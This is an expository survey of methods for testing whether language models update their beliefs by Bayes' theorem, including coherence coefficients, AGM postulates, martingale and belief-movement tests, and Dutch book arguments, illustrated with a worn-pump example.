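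In the game Twenty Questions, a player has to identify a secret object by asking yes-or-no questions. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* is one of two papers that track the probability a model gives to the true answer. The 2026 paper asks the model after each turn whether the secret is the true object, takes the probability from its next words, and computes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. By Bayes' theorem, each answer should multiply the probability of the true object by:

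P(answer if this is the object) / P(answer)

If the answers are always truthful and unambiguous, the probability of the answer given the true object is 1. So the probability of the true object should never fall, and it should double whenever the model had assigned "yes" and "no" equal probability.

*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* found that Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions, and that further training made their updates coherent. But a measure that tracks only the probability given to the true object can't detect updates that are too large. For example, a model that became certain of the right object after one vague clue would score better than a model that updated as Bayes' theorem requires.

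A model's updates can be too large and almost unrelated to the evidence. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about an opponent's poker hand with posteriors calculated from the cards and the opponent's actions. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06. The model gave the weakest class of hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%.

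### The joint-test problem

Suppose a tester gives a system the pump problem and it reports 0.60 instead of 3/7. Its odds have risen from 1/4 to 3/2, a factor of 6. It may have misapplied the likelihood ratio of 3 stated in the problem. Or it may have correctly applied a ratio of 6, perhaps because it thinks a pump in good order sets off the alarm with probability 0.15 instead of 0.30. It could also have applied the right ratio to a prior of 1/3. The test depends on two assumptions, that the system follows Bayes' theorem and that the tester knows its prior and likelihoods. She can conclude from the answer of 0.60 that at least one of them is false, but she can't tell which.

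Almost nothing can refute the claim that a system updates by Bayes' theorem unless the likelihoods are restricted. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, points out that for any prior and posterior strictly between 0 and 1, some likelihoods make the change consistent with the theorem. The theorem still requires, for example, that a credence of 0 stay at 0.

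Seeing many posteriors instead of one hardly helps a tester detect non-Bayesian updating. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites a result by Molavi for a tester who knows the prior and how often each posterior occurs. The data are consistent with Bayesian updating exactly when the average posterior gives no probability to anything the prior ruled out. A system could therefore become surer that a bearing is worn after every observation and still be consistent with Bayesian updating, because it might be wrong about how often each observation occurs.

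Stating the likelihoods in the problem narrows the possibilities only if the system accepts those likelihoods. A tester can't assume that it will, since some models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment ignored a coin's stated bias.

### Comparing a system with its own likelihoods

The tester can also ask the system for its prior and likelihoods. Suppose it gives a prior of 0.20 that the bearing is worn, and a probability of 0.90 that the alarm goes off if it is. If it gives a probability of 0.15 that the alarm goes off when the bearing is in good order, then its posterior of 0.60 follows from its own numbers, and its mistake is about the false-alarm rate. If it gives 0.30 instead, its posterior contradicts its other answers. The tester can also ask beforehand how likely the alarm is to go off at all. The problem's numbers imply 0.42, while a false-alarm rate of 0.15 implies 0.30.

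Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson made an early attempt at this kind of test in 2023. They trained small language models on artificial texts, extracted the models' degrees of belief, and measured how far these violated the rules of logic, probability theory and Bayesian updating. The models were inconsistent at first, but became more coherent after further training on texts they had generated themselves.

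Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, developed a measure that works with ordinary language models, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite novelist. The hypotheses are Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The procedure has four steps:

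1. To get the prior, the researchers give the model a short conversation history followed by "My favourite author is", and record the probability it assigns to each name as the next words.
2. To get the likelihoods, they put a statement of the favourite author first, then "I prefer reading", and record the probability of "social observers". They do this once for each author.
3. To get the posterior, they put the statement about social observers first, then "My favourite author is", and again record the probability of each name.
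4. They calculate two numbers for the pair of authors. The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The observed update is the logarithm of the posterior odds minus the logarithm of the prior odds.

Each probability comes from a separate run of the model, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. For a perfect Bayesian, the expected and observed updates are equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and conversation history, drawn from ten categories. All the models had received only their initial training on text, with no further training as assistants. The results for the largest in each family were:

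| Model | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6B | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Pythia, 12B | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3, 10B | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 15B | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

The coefficient rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91. It also rose significantly with scores on four of six standard tests of ability.

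A system can have a high coefficient even if its updates are the wrong size. Suppose a system always moves its log odds by a tenth of the correct amount. In the pump problem it would go from 0.20 to about 0.22 instead of 0.43, but its coefficient would be 1 because its updates would be exactly proportional to the correct ones. The slope in the table measures how much the observed update rises for each unit of expected update, and Bayes' theorem requires it to be 1. With the Qwen model's slope of 0.48, the engineer's credence would rise only to about 0.30. Even this model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

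Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because a measure based on the size of the errors would give a perfect score to a model that assigned every word the same probability. Such a model would never update, and Bayes' theorem would not require it to. They think this may explain why an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues, which used an error-based measure, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If so, whether larger models count as more Bayesian depends partly on the measure.

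The coefficient is also built from next-word probabilities, which, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out, aren't by themselves strengths of belief. In the example about novelists, a little algebra shows that the expected and observed updates are equal exactly when swapping the order of the two sentences leaves the relative probability of the novelists unchanged. But people order sentences for a purpose. Someone who has just named a favourite novelist may go on to describe what is distinctive about that novelist's books, while someone who starts with general tastes may go on to name a famous example. A model that predicted human writing perfectly could therefore score below 1.

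A later paper, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), avoids part of this difficulty by applying the coefficient to beliefs that models state during games and to beliefs decoded from their internal activity.

### Noise and changes of wording

Eliciting the likelihoods solves the joint-test problem only if the answers are reliable, and small errors in them can change the implied posterior considerably. If a system's answer about false alarms varies between 0.25 and 0.35, the posterior implied by its own numbers varies between 0.47 and 0.39. The effect is worse when false alarms are rare. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.02 to 0.04 halves the likelihood ratio from 45 to 22.5.

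Random errors in the likelihoods also make a system appear to update too little. They spread the expected updates over a wider range without changing the observed updates, so the fitted line becomes flatter. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for a similar bias in a related test of the martingale property. If the errors in Imran and colleagues' expected and observed updates are random and independent, the true slope lies between the fitted slope and the fitted slope divided by the square of the correlation. For the Qwen model in the table, that range is 0.48 to 0.87. The upper limit is below 1 for all five models, so such noise could explain much of the apparent conservatism but not all of it.

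Models' stated likelihoods can also be too extreme to be useful. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated several experiments on human judgement with GPT-4o and Claude. In one, the models' posteriors were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, although the differences were statistically significant. In another, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models had given the evidence a probability of zero under one of the hypotheses. When the ratio is infinite, Bayes' theorem requires a posterior of 1 from any prior above zero. A posterior of 0.97 is then 3 percentage points too low as a probability but infinitely too low in log odds, so whether the model passes depends on the scale used.

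Averaging over repeated questions reduces random errors, but it can't remove a consistent effect of wording. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they rephrased a prompt or translated it into another language. When they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information, the results were often inconsistent. This weakens the case for averaging, because questions about a prior, a likelihood and a posterior are substantially different prompts. Stable answers to rewordings of each question don't show that the three answers are consistent with one another.

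Asking all the questions in one conversation makes the answers more coherent, but it weakens the test. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations often violated basic rules, such as the rule that a claim can't be more probable than anything that follows from it. Within a single dialogue, the stronger models were mostly coherent, which may be because they can make new answers fit their earlier ones. If a model has already given a prior of 0.20 and likelihoods of 0.90 and 0.30, it can calculate 3/7 from them, even if it would have given a different answer about the pump without being asked for the other numbers.

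### Beliefs without numbers

Some tests avoid probabilities and ask only what a system believes outright. They draw on a theory known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and lays down rules, called postulates, for revising the set when she learns something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates, of which five matter here:

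- Success: she believes the new information.
- Consistency: her beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Inclusion: she adds nothing beyond what follows from the new information together with her old beliefs.
- Vacuity: if the new information is compatible with her old beliefs, she gives none of them up.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent pieces of information change her beliefs in the same way.

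Suppose the engineer believes the bearing is in good order and there is a spare in the storeroom. She then learns that the bearing is worn. She should accept this and stop believing the bearing is in good order, but she shouldn't conclude that the motor is failing too. It would also be odd for her to stop believing there is a spare.

*AGM-Bench* uses 2,400 artificial scenarios to test these five postulates and a sixth it calls Preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs to remain stable. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) instead uses that name for Vacuity. Seven language models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Satisfying Success is weak evidence of rational updating, because a model that believes whatever it reads will also satisfy it. Success is also the most disputed of the basic postulates, because it requires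 accepting new information even when it is absurd. An engineer who reads an absurd claim about how her pump works should keep her old beliefs.

The basic postulates put few constraints on repeated revision, so Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more, which *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* sets out. One applies when a later report contradicts an earlier one. If the engineer hears that the bearing is worn and then that it is in good order, she should end up with the same beliefs as if she had heard only the second report. In AGM-Bench, models often held on to information that had been withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions but got worse faster when the revisions were repeated. Both are old, so newer models may do better. *DeltaLogic*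 tests small models for related failures by slightly changing a premise after the model's first answer.

An agent can violate these postulates while updating as Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose the engineer believes anything she gives a credence above 0.90, and her credence that the bearing is good is 0.95. She gives the alarm a probability of 0.33, so hearing it contradicts nothing she believes, and Vacuity requires her to keep all her beliefs. But conditionalization lowers her credence that the bearing is good to about 0.86, below her threshold for belief. A test based on these postulates could therefore mark a Bayesian down for updating correctly. This matters less for AGM-Bench if its scenarios present their premises as certain, and it doesn't justify a model's dropping beliefs unrelated to the new information.

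### What the fit and as-if claims can draw on

The fit claim says that a system's outputs agree with conditionalization on the cases tried. If that means exact agreement, the claim is false for most of the models in these studies. It is more accurate as an approximation, especially when a model can reason before it answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on Twenty Questions and on an artificial world called ProteinWorld. Without reasoning, their answers deviated from the correct posteriors. With reasoning, the models typically used thousands of tokens to recheck a posterior that was already correct. So the fit claim may well hold for recent models on problems that give them all the information needed for the calculation. There is much less evidence for it when the models have to supply the likelihoods themselves.

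The as-if claim requires the same behaviour on untested cases, and the effects of format count against it. An agent who conditionalizes wouldn't change her estimate of a coin's bias just because the flips arrived in batches of ten. She would also use what she had learned about a viewer when predicting his next rating. The models that failed these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the failures may not carry over to the strongest current systems. But there is also little evidence that those systems would pass.

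The rule a model follows can also depend on its instructions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models' updates were roughly Bayesian by default, with predictable deviations that persisted even when the researchers told the models to follow Bayes' theorem. The researchers could also get large models to follow other rules accurately, such as David Grether's, which raises the prior odds and the likelihood ratio to separate powers before multiplying them. An as-if claim about such a model has to specify the prompt, because the same network behaves like a Bayesian or a biased reasoner depending on the prompt.

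The claim that a system behaves as if it were Bayesian may also have to specify which conversation it covers. Such a system should answer as if from a single coherent set of credences, but models' answers in separate conversations often don't fit any such set. A defender of the claim could say that each conversation creates its own reasoner, with its own prior. This fits the finding that stronger models are mostly coherent within a dialogue, but it makes the claim harder to test. The tester can no longer compare a prior from one conversation with a posterior from another, and if she asks for both in the same conversation, the first answer may influence the second.

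## Can belief changes be tested without knowing the right answer?

A tester rarely knows the correct posterior for the questions people most want answered, such as who will win an election, and a system's stated likelihoods are often unreliable. Economists have developed tests that use only the credences a system reports as evidence comes in. These tests rely on the fact that an agent who conditionalizes can't expect her credence to be higher or lower tomorrow than it is today.

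### The martingale property

Suppose the engineer with credence 0.20 in a worn bearing is about to find out whether the alarm goes off. She gives the alarm a probability of 0.42, and if she hears it her credence will rise to 3/7. If the pump stays silent, her credence will fall to 0.02/0.58, or about 0.03. The expected value of her new credence is:

0.42 × 3/7 + 0.58 × 0.02/0.58 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20

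This equals her present credence, as it must for anyone who plans to conditionalize on whichever of E and not-E she learns:

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H)

The same reasoning works for any number of possible observations. The result is called the martingale property, because a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present one.

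An agent who violates it has made a mistake by her own standards. Suppose her credence in a claim is 0.20 and she is certain that it will be 0.30 tomorrow. If she thinks tomorrow's credence will be better informed, she has no reason to wait before adopting it. She will also lose money if she trades at prices that match her credences. Today she will sell a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true for $20, and tomorrow she will buy it back for $30, losing $10 whether or not the claim is true.

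A rational agent can still predict some things about her changes of mind. As *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* points out, someone who has already seen most of the evidence can expect her next change to be small. She may also know which direction is more likely. The engineer thinks her credence will probably fall, because silence is more likely than the alarm, but the possible rise is larger than the possible fall by enough to make the expected change zero.

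The balance holds only on average, so a tester needs many cases about different facts. Across many pumps, 20% of which have worn bearings, the engineer's average credence stays at 0.20 after she has listened for the alarm. Across the worn pumps alone, it rises to 0.39, even though she has made no mistake.

### Two tests

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the property by fitting a straight line to many changes of credence:

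new credence − old credence = constant + M × old credence

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be close to zero for a system with the martingale property. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a credence that starts at 0.9 changes by 0.08 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1. A negative score means that high and low credences tend to move closer together. The score does not include the constant, so a system that always raised its credences by 0.05 would score zero even though it violated the property every time.

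Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a credence moves with how much uncertainty it removes. For a change from p to q, they define movement as (q − p)². They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. The difference between movement and the reduction in uncertainty simplifies to:

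(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The martingale property implies that the expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side is zero in expectation. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, for a single change or a whole sequence. Someone who keeps changing her mind by large amounts without becoming more certain is probably not updating rationally.

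The right-hand side is positive when a credence moves towards 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty, so excess movement measures a tendency to return there. The two tests are closely related, because if the average change across a sample is zero, excess movement equals −2M times the variance of the old credences. Overreaction to evidence typically makes excess movement positive and the Martingale Score negative, and entrenchment does the opposite.

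Augenblick and Rabin's test can sometimes reject a single sequence of credences. If a Bayesian starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth, her expected total movement (the sum of her squared changes in credence) is 0.25, whatever evidence she receives on the way. The probability that her total exceeds 5 is at most 5%, since a higher probability would push the expected value above 0.25. A finer argument lowers the limit to about 2.07. No similar argument works for too little movement. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and each day without one, observers grow slightly more confident that he will win. If he never makes one, they can go from 0.5 to certainty in hundreds of tiny steps, with almost no total movement, and still be updating correctly.

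Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found 20% more belief movement than uncertainty reduction. The test can also detect faults that a calibration check can miss. For example, a forecaster who responds correctly to the latest signal but forgets earlier ones can be perfectly calibrated, even though her credence never settles.

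### Overreaction that passes

Suppose a system starts with a credence of 0.5 and receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. A Bayesian moves to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the signal. The table compares this Bayesian with an overreactor, which moves to 0.9 or 0.1, an underreactor, which moves to 0.6 or 0.4, and a system that ignores the signal. All four then learn the truth and move to 0 or 1.

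| System | Movement after the signal | Uncertainty reduction after the signal | Expected total movement | Total uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overreactor | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Underreactor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Never moves from 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After the signal, every system passes. The overreactor's credence has moved by 0.4, so its movement is 0.4² = 0.16, and its uncertainty has also fallen by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. The overreaction shows up only when the truth is revealed. The credence then moves by 0.1 in the 80% of cases where it was on the right side, and by 0.9 in the other 20%. The expected movement in this last step is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which brings the total to 0.33.

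Every change that starts from exactly 0.5 passes Augenblick and Rabin's test, because 2p − 1 is then zero. They acknowledge that a system that always went from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass, though it blatantly violates the martingale property. The Martingale Score can't detect this violation either, since a tester can't fit a slope when all the old credences are the same.

If the system starts from a different credence, the tester may catch overreaction before learning the truth. Suppose an overreacting engineer squares every likelihood ratio. Her credence goes from 0.20 to 0.69 when she hears the alarm and to 0.005 when she doesn't. Over many pumps, her average credence rises from 0.20 to 0.29, and her movement exceeds her uncertainty reduction by about 0.056 per pump.

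The system that stays at 0.5 until the truth is revealed still passes once its final step is counted. That step has a movement of 0.5² = 0.25, which equals the uncertainty it removes. A system could therefore ignore all the evidence it was given and get a perfect result. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that this tolerance can be an advantage, since a rational person may have missed a signal, but that explanation is less convincing for a language model when the evidence is in its prompt.

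Pooling results from different kinds of evidence can also hide faults. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If a tester averages over both kinds of signal, the excess belief movement from the weak ones may cancel the shortfall from the strong ones.

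### Why so many patterns are consistent with Bayes' theorem

The overreactor passes at first because her credences are the same as those of a Bayesian who received a more accurate signal. If a signal is right 90% of the time, a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 should move to 0.9 or 0.1. The system that never moves matches a Bayesian who thinks the signal is worthless.

A tester can construct such a signal for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. Suppose the system ends at credence q in a share s of cases. She imagines a signal that appears in just those cases, with these likelihoods:

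P(signal | H) = s × q / P(H)

P(signal | not-H) = s × (1 − q) / P(not-H)

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior after this signal is q. The likelihoods for all the signals add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior. For the overreactor, s is 0.5 and q is 0.9, which gives likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1.

Even posteriors that don't average to the prior may come from conditionalization, because the expected value in the martingale property uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, compares what follows from different assumptions about the agent's knowledge. For a single hypothesis with a prior strictly between 0 and 1, the results are:

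| What the tester assumes about the agent | What Bayesian updating requires |
|---|---|
| She knows how often each observation occurs | The average posterior equals the prior |
| She knows which observations are possible, but may be wrong about how often they occur | Some posteriors are above the prior and some below, unless her credence never changes |
| She gives some probability to every observation that does occur, but may also expect ones that never do | Nothing |

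Suppose the engineer's alarm is faulty and goes off on every pump, worn or not. Her credence rises from 0.20 to 3/7 every time, which violates the first two conditions. She has still conditionalized correctly, but with a mistaken view of the alarm, which she expected to stay silent 58% of the time.

The condition in the middle row comes from Shmaya and Yariv's *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (2016). They show that if an experimenter places no restrictions on how her subjects understand the experiment, any behaviour is consistent with standard updating, even behaviour that looks overconfident or stubborn. This is the same joint-test problem, but without stated likelihoods to narrow the possibilities. Shmaya and Yariv think an experimenter can plausibly limit what subjects may suppose by generating the information during the experiment, for example by drawing balls from an urn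 in front of them. This is less effective for a language model that only reads the tester's account of the draws.

He et al. call the martingale property "the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality" and cite Molavi, but Molavi's theorem doesn't support this. He shows that the prior equals the average posterior only by also assuming that the agent has correct beliefs about how often signals occur. Without that assumption, an agent can conditionalize and still violate the property in a tester's data, as the engineer with the faulty alarm does. Satisfying the property isn't sufficient for Bayesian rationality either, since the overreactor's credences satisfy it after an 80% signal. In a later version of his paper, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi doubts that anyone can test Bayesian updating in many environments.

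A violation still shows that the system either updates wrongly or misjudges what evidence it will get, though it doesn't show which. Someone relying on the system's forecasts would want to know about either problem.

### Entrenchment when models reason

He and colleagues applied their score to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, that reasoned about questions without receiving new evidence. The questions covered forecasts, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Each model reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself, and was either instructed in a system prompt to argue only for its existing belief, instructed in one to consider that it might be wrong, or given no system prompt.

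When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three negative scores all came from the prompt that told the models to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The average score per step of reasoning was 0.103 on the disputed opinions, 0.086 on the papers and 0.037 on the forecasts. Debate reduced entrenchment. In debates about forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

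These scores may not measure the models' own credences. He and colleagues distrusted the probabilities that models state, so they had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and assign a probability to every step. They told GPT-4o to give its own assessment as an independent observer. It saw the whole chain of reasoning at once, so the conclusion could have influenced the probabilities it gave to earlier steps. Suppose a model's credence starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.7 on some questions and to 0.3 on others. If GPT-4o's starting numbers lean slightly towards the conclusions, it might record 0.52 for the first group and 0.48 for the second. The recorded credences would then rise from 0.52 to 0.7 and fall from 0.48 to 0.3, which looks like entrenchment even though the model had none. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with those of two human evaluators (0.88 and 0.72), but the humans followed the same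 procedure and might have made the same error.

A positive score can also have a harmless cause. If a model starts out too cautious, with a credence of 0.6 in claims that are true 80% of the time, good reasoning should make it more confident. He and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. On forecasting questions, the combinations of model, prompt and method with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. The Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 where the Martingale Score was near zero, and worse than 0.25 where it was about 0.04. If the models had been correcting excessive caution, their forecasts should have improved. But this is a correlation across setups, and He and colleagues didn't establish the same link for their questions about scientific papers.

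### Overreaction when models receive data

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, from September 2026, found the opposite tendency in models that did receive new evidence. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on seven datasets from fields such as protein engineering and catalysis. In each round, a model chose a batch of experiments and saw the results before choosing the next batch.

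The researchers estimated the models' beliefs in two ways. In the first, a judge model read the reasoning and gave, for each component of an experiment, the probability that each option belonged to the best combination. In the second, the researchers inferred beliefs from how often each option appeared in the chosen batch. This second measure reflects more than belief, because a scientist may test an unpromising option to learn more about it. The two estimates correlated at 0.76 across 673,702 beliefs.

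Random errors in such estimates can make a rational system appear to overreact. If an estimate is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the credence will seem to have fallen back. In Augenblick and Rabin's test, independent errors with a standard deviation of σ add 2σ² to the expected excess movement at each step. With σ = 0.05, each step adds 0.005, so ten steps add 0.05, a fifth of the total movement expected of a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and learns the truth. The same errors lower the Martingale Score, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

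After correcting both tests for this bias, the biochemical study still found positive excess movement and a negative Martingale Score at every step. The models overreacted whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels or removed the chemistry altogether. Their beliefs changed most after the first results.

Subtracting noise makes sense only if the noise comes from the measurement. Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random fluctuations may be real changes in what a person believes, in which case a test of rationality should count them. For language models, measurement noise is hard to distinguish from real changes in belief, because reasoning about the same case twice can lead to quite different probabilities, as Smolin and Wilder found.

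The models may also have started with overconfident beliefs about chemistry and then updated correctly. Their credences would then tend to fall back towards the middle as data arrived, which both tests would count as overreaction. This explanation would fit the large changes after the first results, but it fits less well with the overreaction in prompts without chemistry, where the models had little to be overconfident about.

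The biochemical study and *Martingale Score* are compatible, because a model could become more attached to its opinion while it reasons alone and still give too much weight to new data. But the biochemical study shows that entrenchment isn't a general feature of how models change their beliefs.

### Letting the model supply its own evidence

A tester can avoid the problem of mistaken expectations by having the model generate the evidence itself. In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes took a similar approach when they tested the martingale property on artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers. Kim, Lee and colleagues report in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) that Falck's team found violations and concluded that language models aren't Bayesian in general.

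Kim and colleagues tested whether the violations persist in ordinary question answering. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Before each answer, they computed the exact probability the model gave each option. The model drew every answer from these probabilities, so they had to match how often each answer would occur. The probabilities drifted on average over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from separate, ordinary runs into the prompt at the start removed most of the drift.

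A model can drift in this way and still be coherent. The martingale property concerns a credence in one fixed claim, such as "the tenth answer will be C". A model that writes by sampling from its own probabilities satisfies the property for such claims by the rules of probability. Kim and colleagues instead tracked the probability that the next answer is C, which is a claim about a different answer each time. This probability should stay the same on average if the model treats its answers as repeated draws from one unchanging source. A model that drifts may instead be predicting that later items in a list will differ from earlier ones, as they often do when people write lists.

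The later stability also doesn't show that the model has become Bayesian about the question. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it. A system could satisfy even the full property by ignoring the question after its first answer and repeating one of its earlier answers, picked at random each time.

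## Do consistent choices show that a system acts on updated beliefs?

A system could report probabilities that pass all the tests described so far and never use them. Suppose a maintenance program writes "43%" after each alarm, but stops the pump whenever an alarm goes off, whatever it has written. Its reports obey Bayes' theorem but have no effect on what it does, so they can't be used to explain or predict when it stops a pump. Researchers therefore also test whether a system's choices fit its stated probabilities. One of the best-known arguments for conditionalization also depends on choices, those of people who are willing to bet at their own odds.

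### The sure-loss argument for conditionalization

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, such as a pair of bets that costs someone with incoherent credences $105 and returns $100. David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument that applies to changes in credence, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Suppose the engineer's credences before she listens for the alarm are the usual ones: 0.42 that it will go off, and 3/7 that the bearing is worn if it does. But she plans to raise her credence to 0.60, not 3/7, if she hears it. A bookmaker who knows her plan can propose three trades:

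1. Before she listens, he buys a bet from her for $42.86. She must pay him $100 if the bearing is worn, but if the alarm stays silent they cancel the bet and she returns his money.
2. Also before she listens, he sells her a bet for $7.20 that pays $17.14 if the alarm goes off.
3. If the alarm goes off, he sells her a bet for $60 that pays $100 if the bearing is worn.

She considers each price fair when he proposes it, because it equals the payout times her credence at that moment.

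| | Alarm goes off | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the bearing that she sells | +$42.86 | $0 |
| Bet on the alarm | +$9.94 | −$7.20 |
| Bet on the bearing that she buys | −$60.00 | No bet |
| Total | −$7.20 | −$7.20 |

The table leaves out the $100 payouts because they cancel. If the bearing is worn, she pays $100 on one bet and collects $100 on the other. So she loses $7.20 whatever happens, or 0.072 for each dollar of payout. In general:

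loss = payout × P(E) × |planned credence − P(H | E)|

If she planned to raise her credence too little, the bookmaker would switch sides on the two bearing bets but still sell her the alarm bet. In 1987 Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can't construct such a set of trades against someone who plans to conditionalize.

An engineer can move to 0.60 without exposing herself to a sure loss if she thinks that a pump in good order sets off the alarm with probability 0.15, because her conditional credence is then 0.60.

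The argument applies only to plans that someone else can know in advance. If the engineer has no plan and just ends up with a probability of 0.60 after the alarm, the bookmaker could not have known whether to begin by buying or selling. Bas van Fraassen concluded that anyone who adopts a rule for updating should adopt conditionalization, but that nobody has to adopt a rule. This limitation matters less for a language model than for a person, because the bookmaker can run a copy of the model with the alarm in its prompt before proposing any bets. But if the model reasons before answering, its probability may differ from run to run, so he would need many runs to learn even its average response.

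A person can also lose to a bookmaker without making an error of belief. In 1991 David Christensen compared the engineer's position to that of a married couple with different credences. If the husband's credence in a claim is 3/7 and the wife's is 0.60, a bookmaker can buy a bet on the claim from him, sell it to her at a higher price and make a guaranteed profit from the household, though neither of them is irrational. It isn't obvious why a person's credences on Monday and Tuesday should agree more closely than a husband's and wife's.

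Defenders of the argument reply that the money only illustrates a fault in the plan. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that the plan is faulty even without bets, if the engineer judges it by how accurate she expects it to make her. By her current credences, moving to 0.60 after an alarm adds (0.60 − 3/7)², or about 0.029, to her expected Brier penalty. Since she gives the alarm a probability of 0.42, the plan's expected penalty is about 0.012 higher than that of conditionalizing. This answers the complaint about money, but it still evaluates the plan in advance, so neither argument applies to someone who never made a plan.

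To measure sure losses, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall in various ranges, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at those probabilities. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone who bought the first two bets and sold the third would gain 0.0334 for certain, or about 0.011 per dollar staked. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models with the most coherent forecasts also tended to have the best Brier scores. But the models placed no bets, and each calculation used probabilities based on the same evidence, so the study measures coherence at one time. Lewis's argument would require a conditional probability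 from before the evidence and a new probability from after it.

### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Yamin and colleagues did collect decisions, using four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The first two tasks used real patient records, and the others used probability models built by a paediatrician. Each task covered 200 patients, and the researchers put every question five times to GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, GPT-5 with minimal effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations.

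They don't assume that a rational agent always picks the best act. Their standard is an agent who chooses each act with some probability q, so as to maximize:

sum over acts of q(act) × expected utility of the act − C(q)

Here C is a penalty that can make the agent spread her choices over several acts. Depending on the form of C, she may choose partly at random or stay close to a default policy. The utility of an act is allowed to depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the notes. Without that restriction, a defender could explain any decision by attributing to the model a preference for diagnosing patients with exactly those notes.

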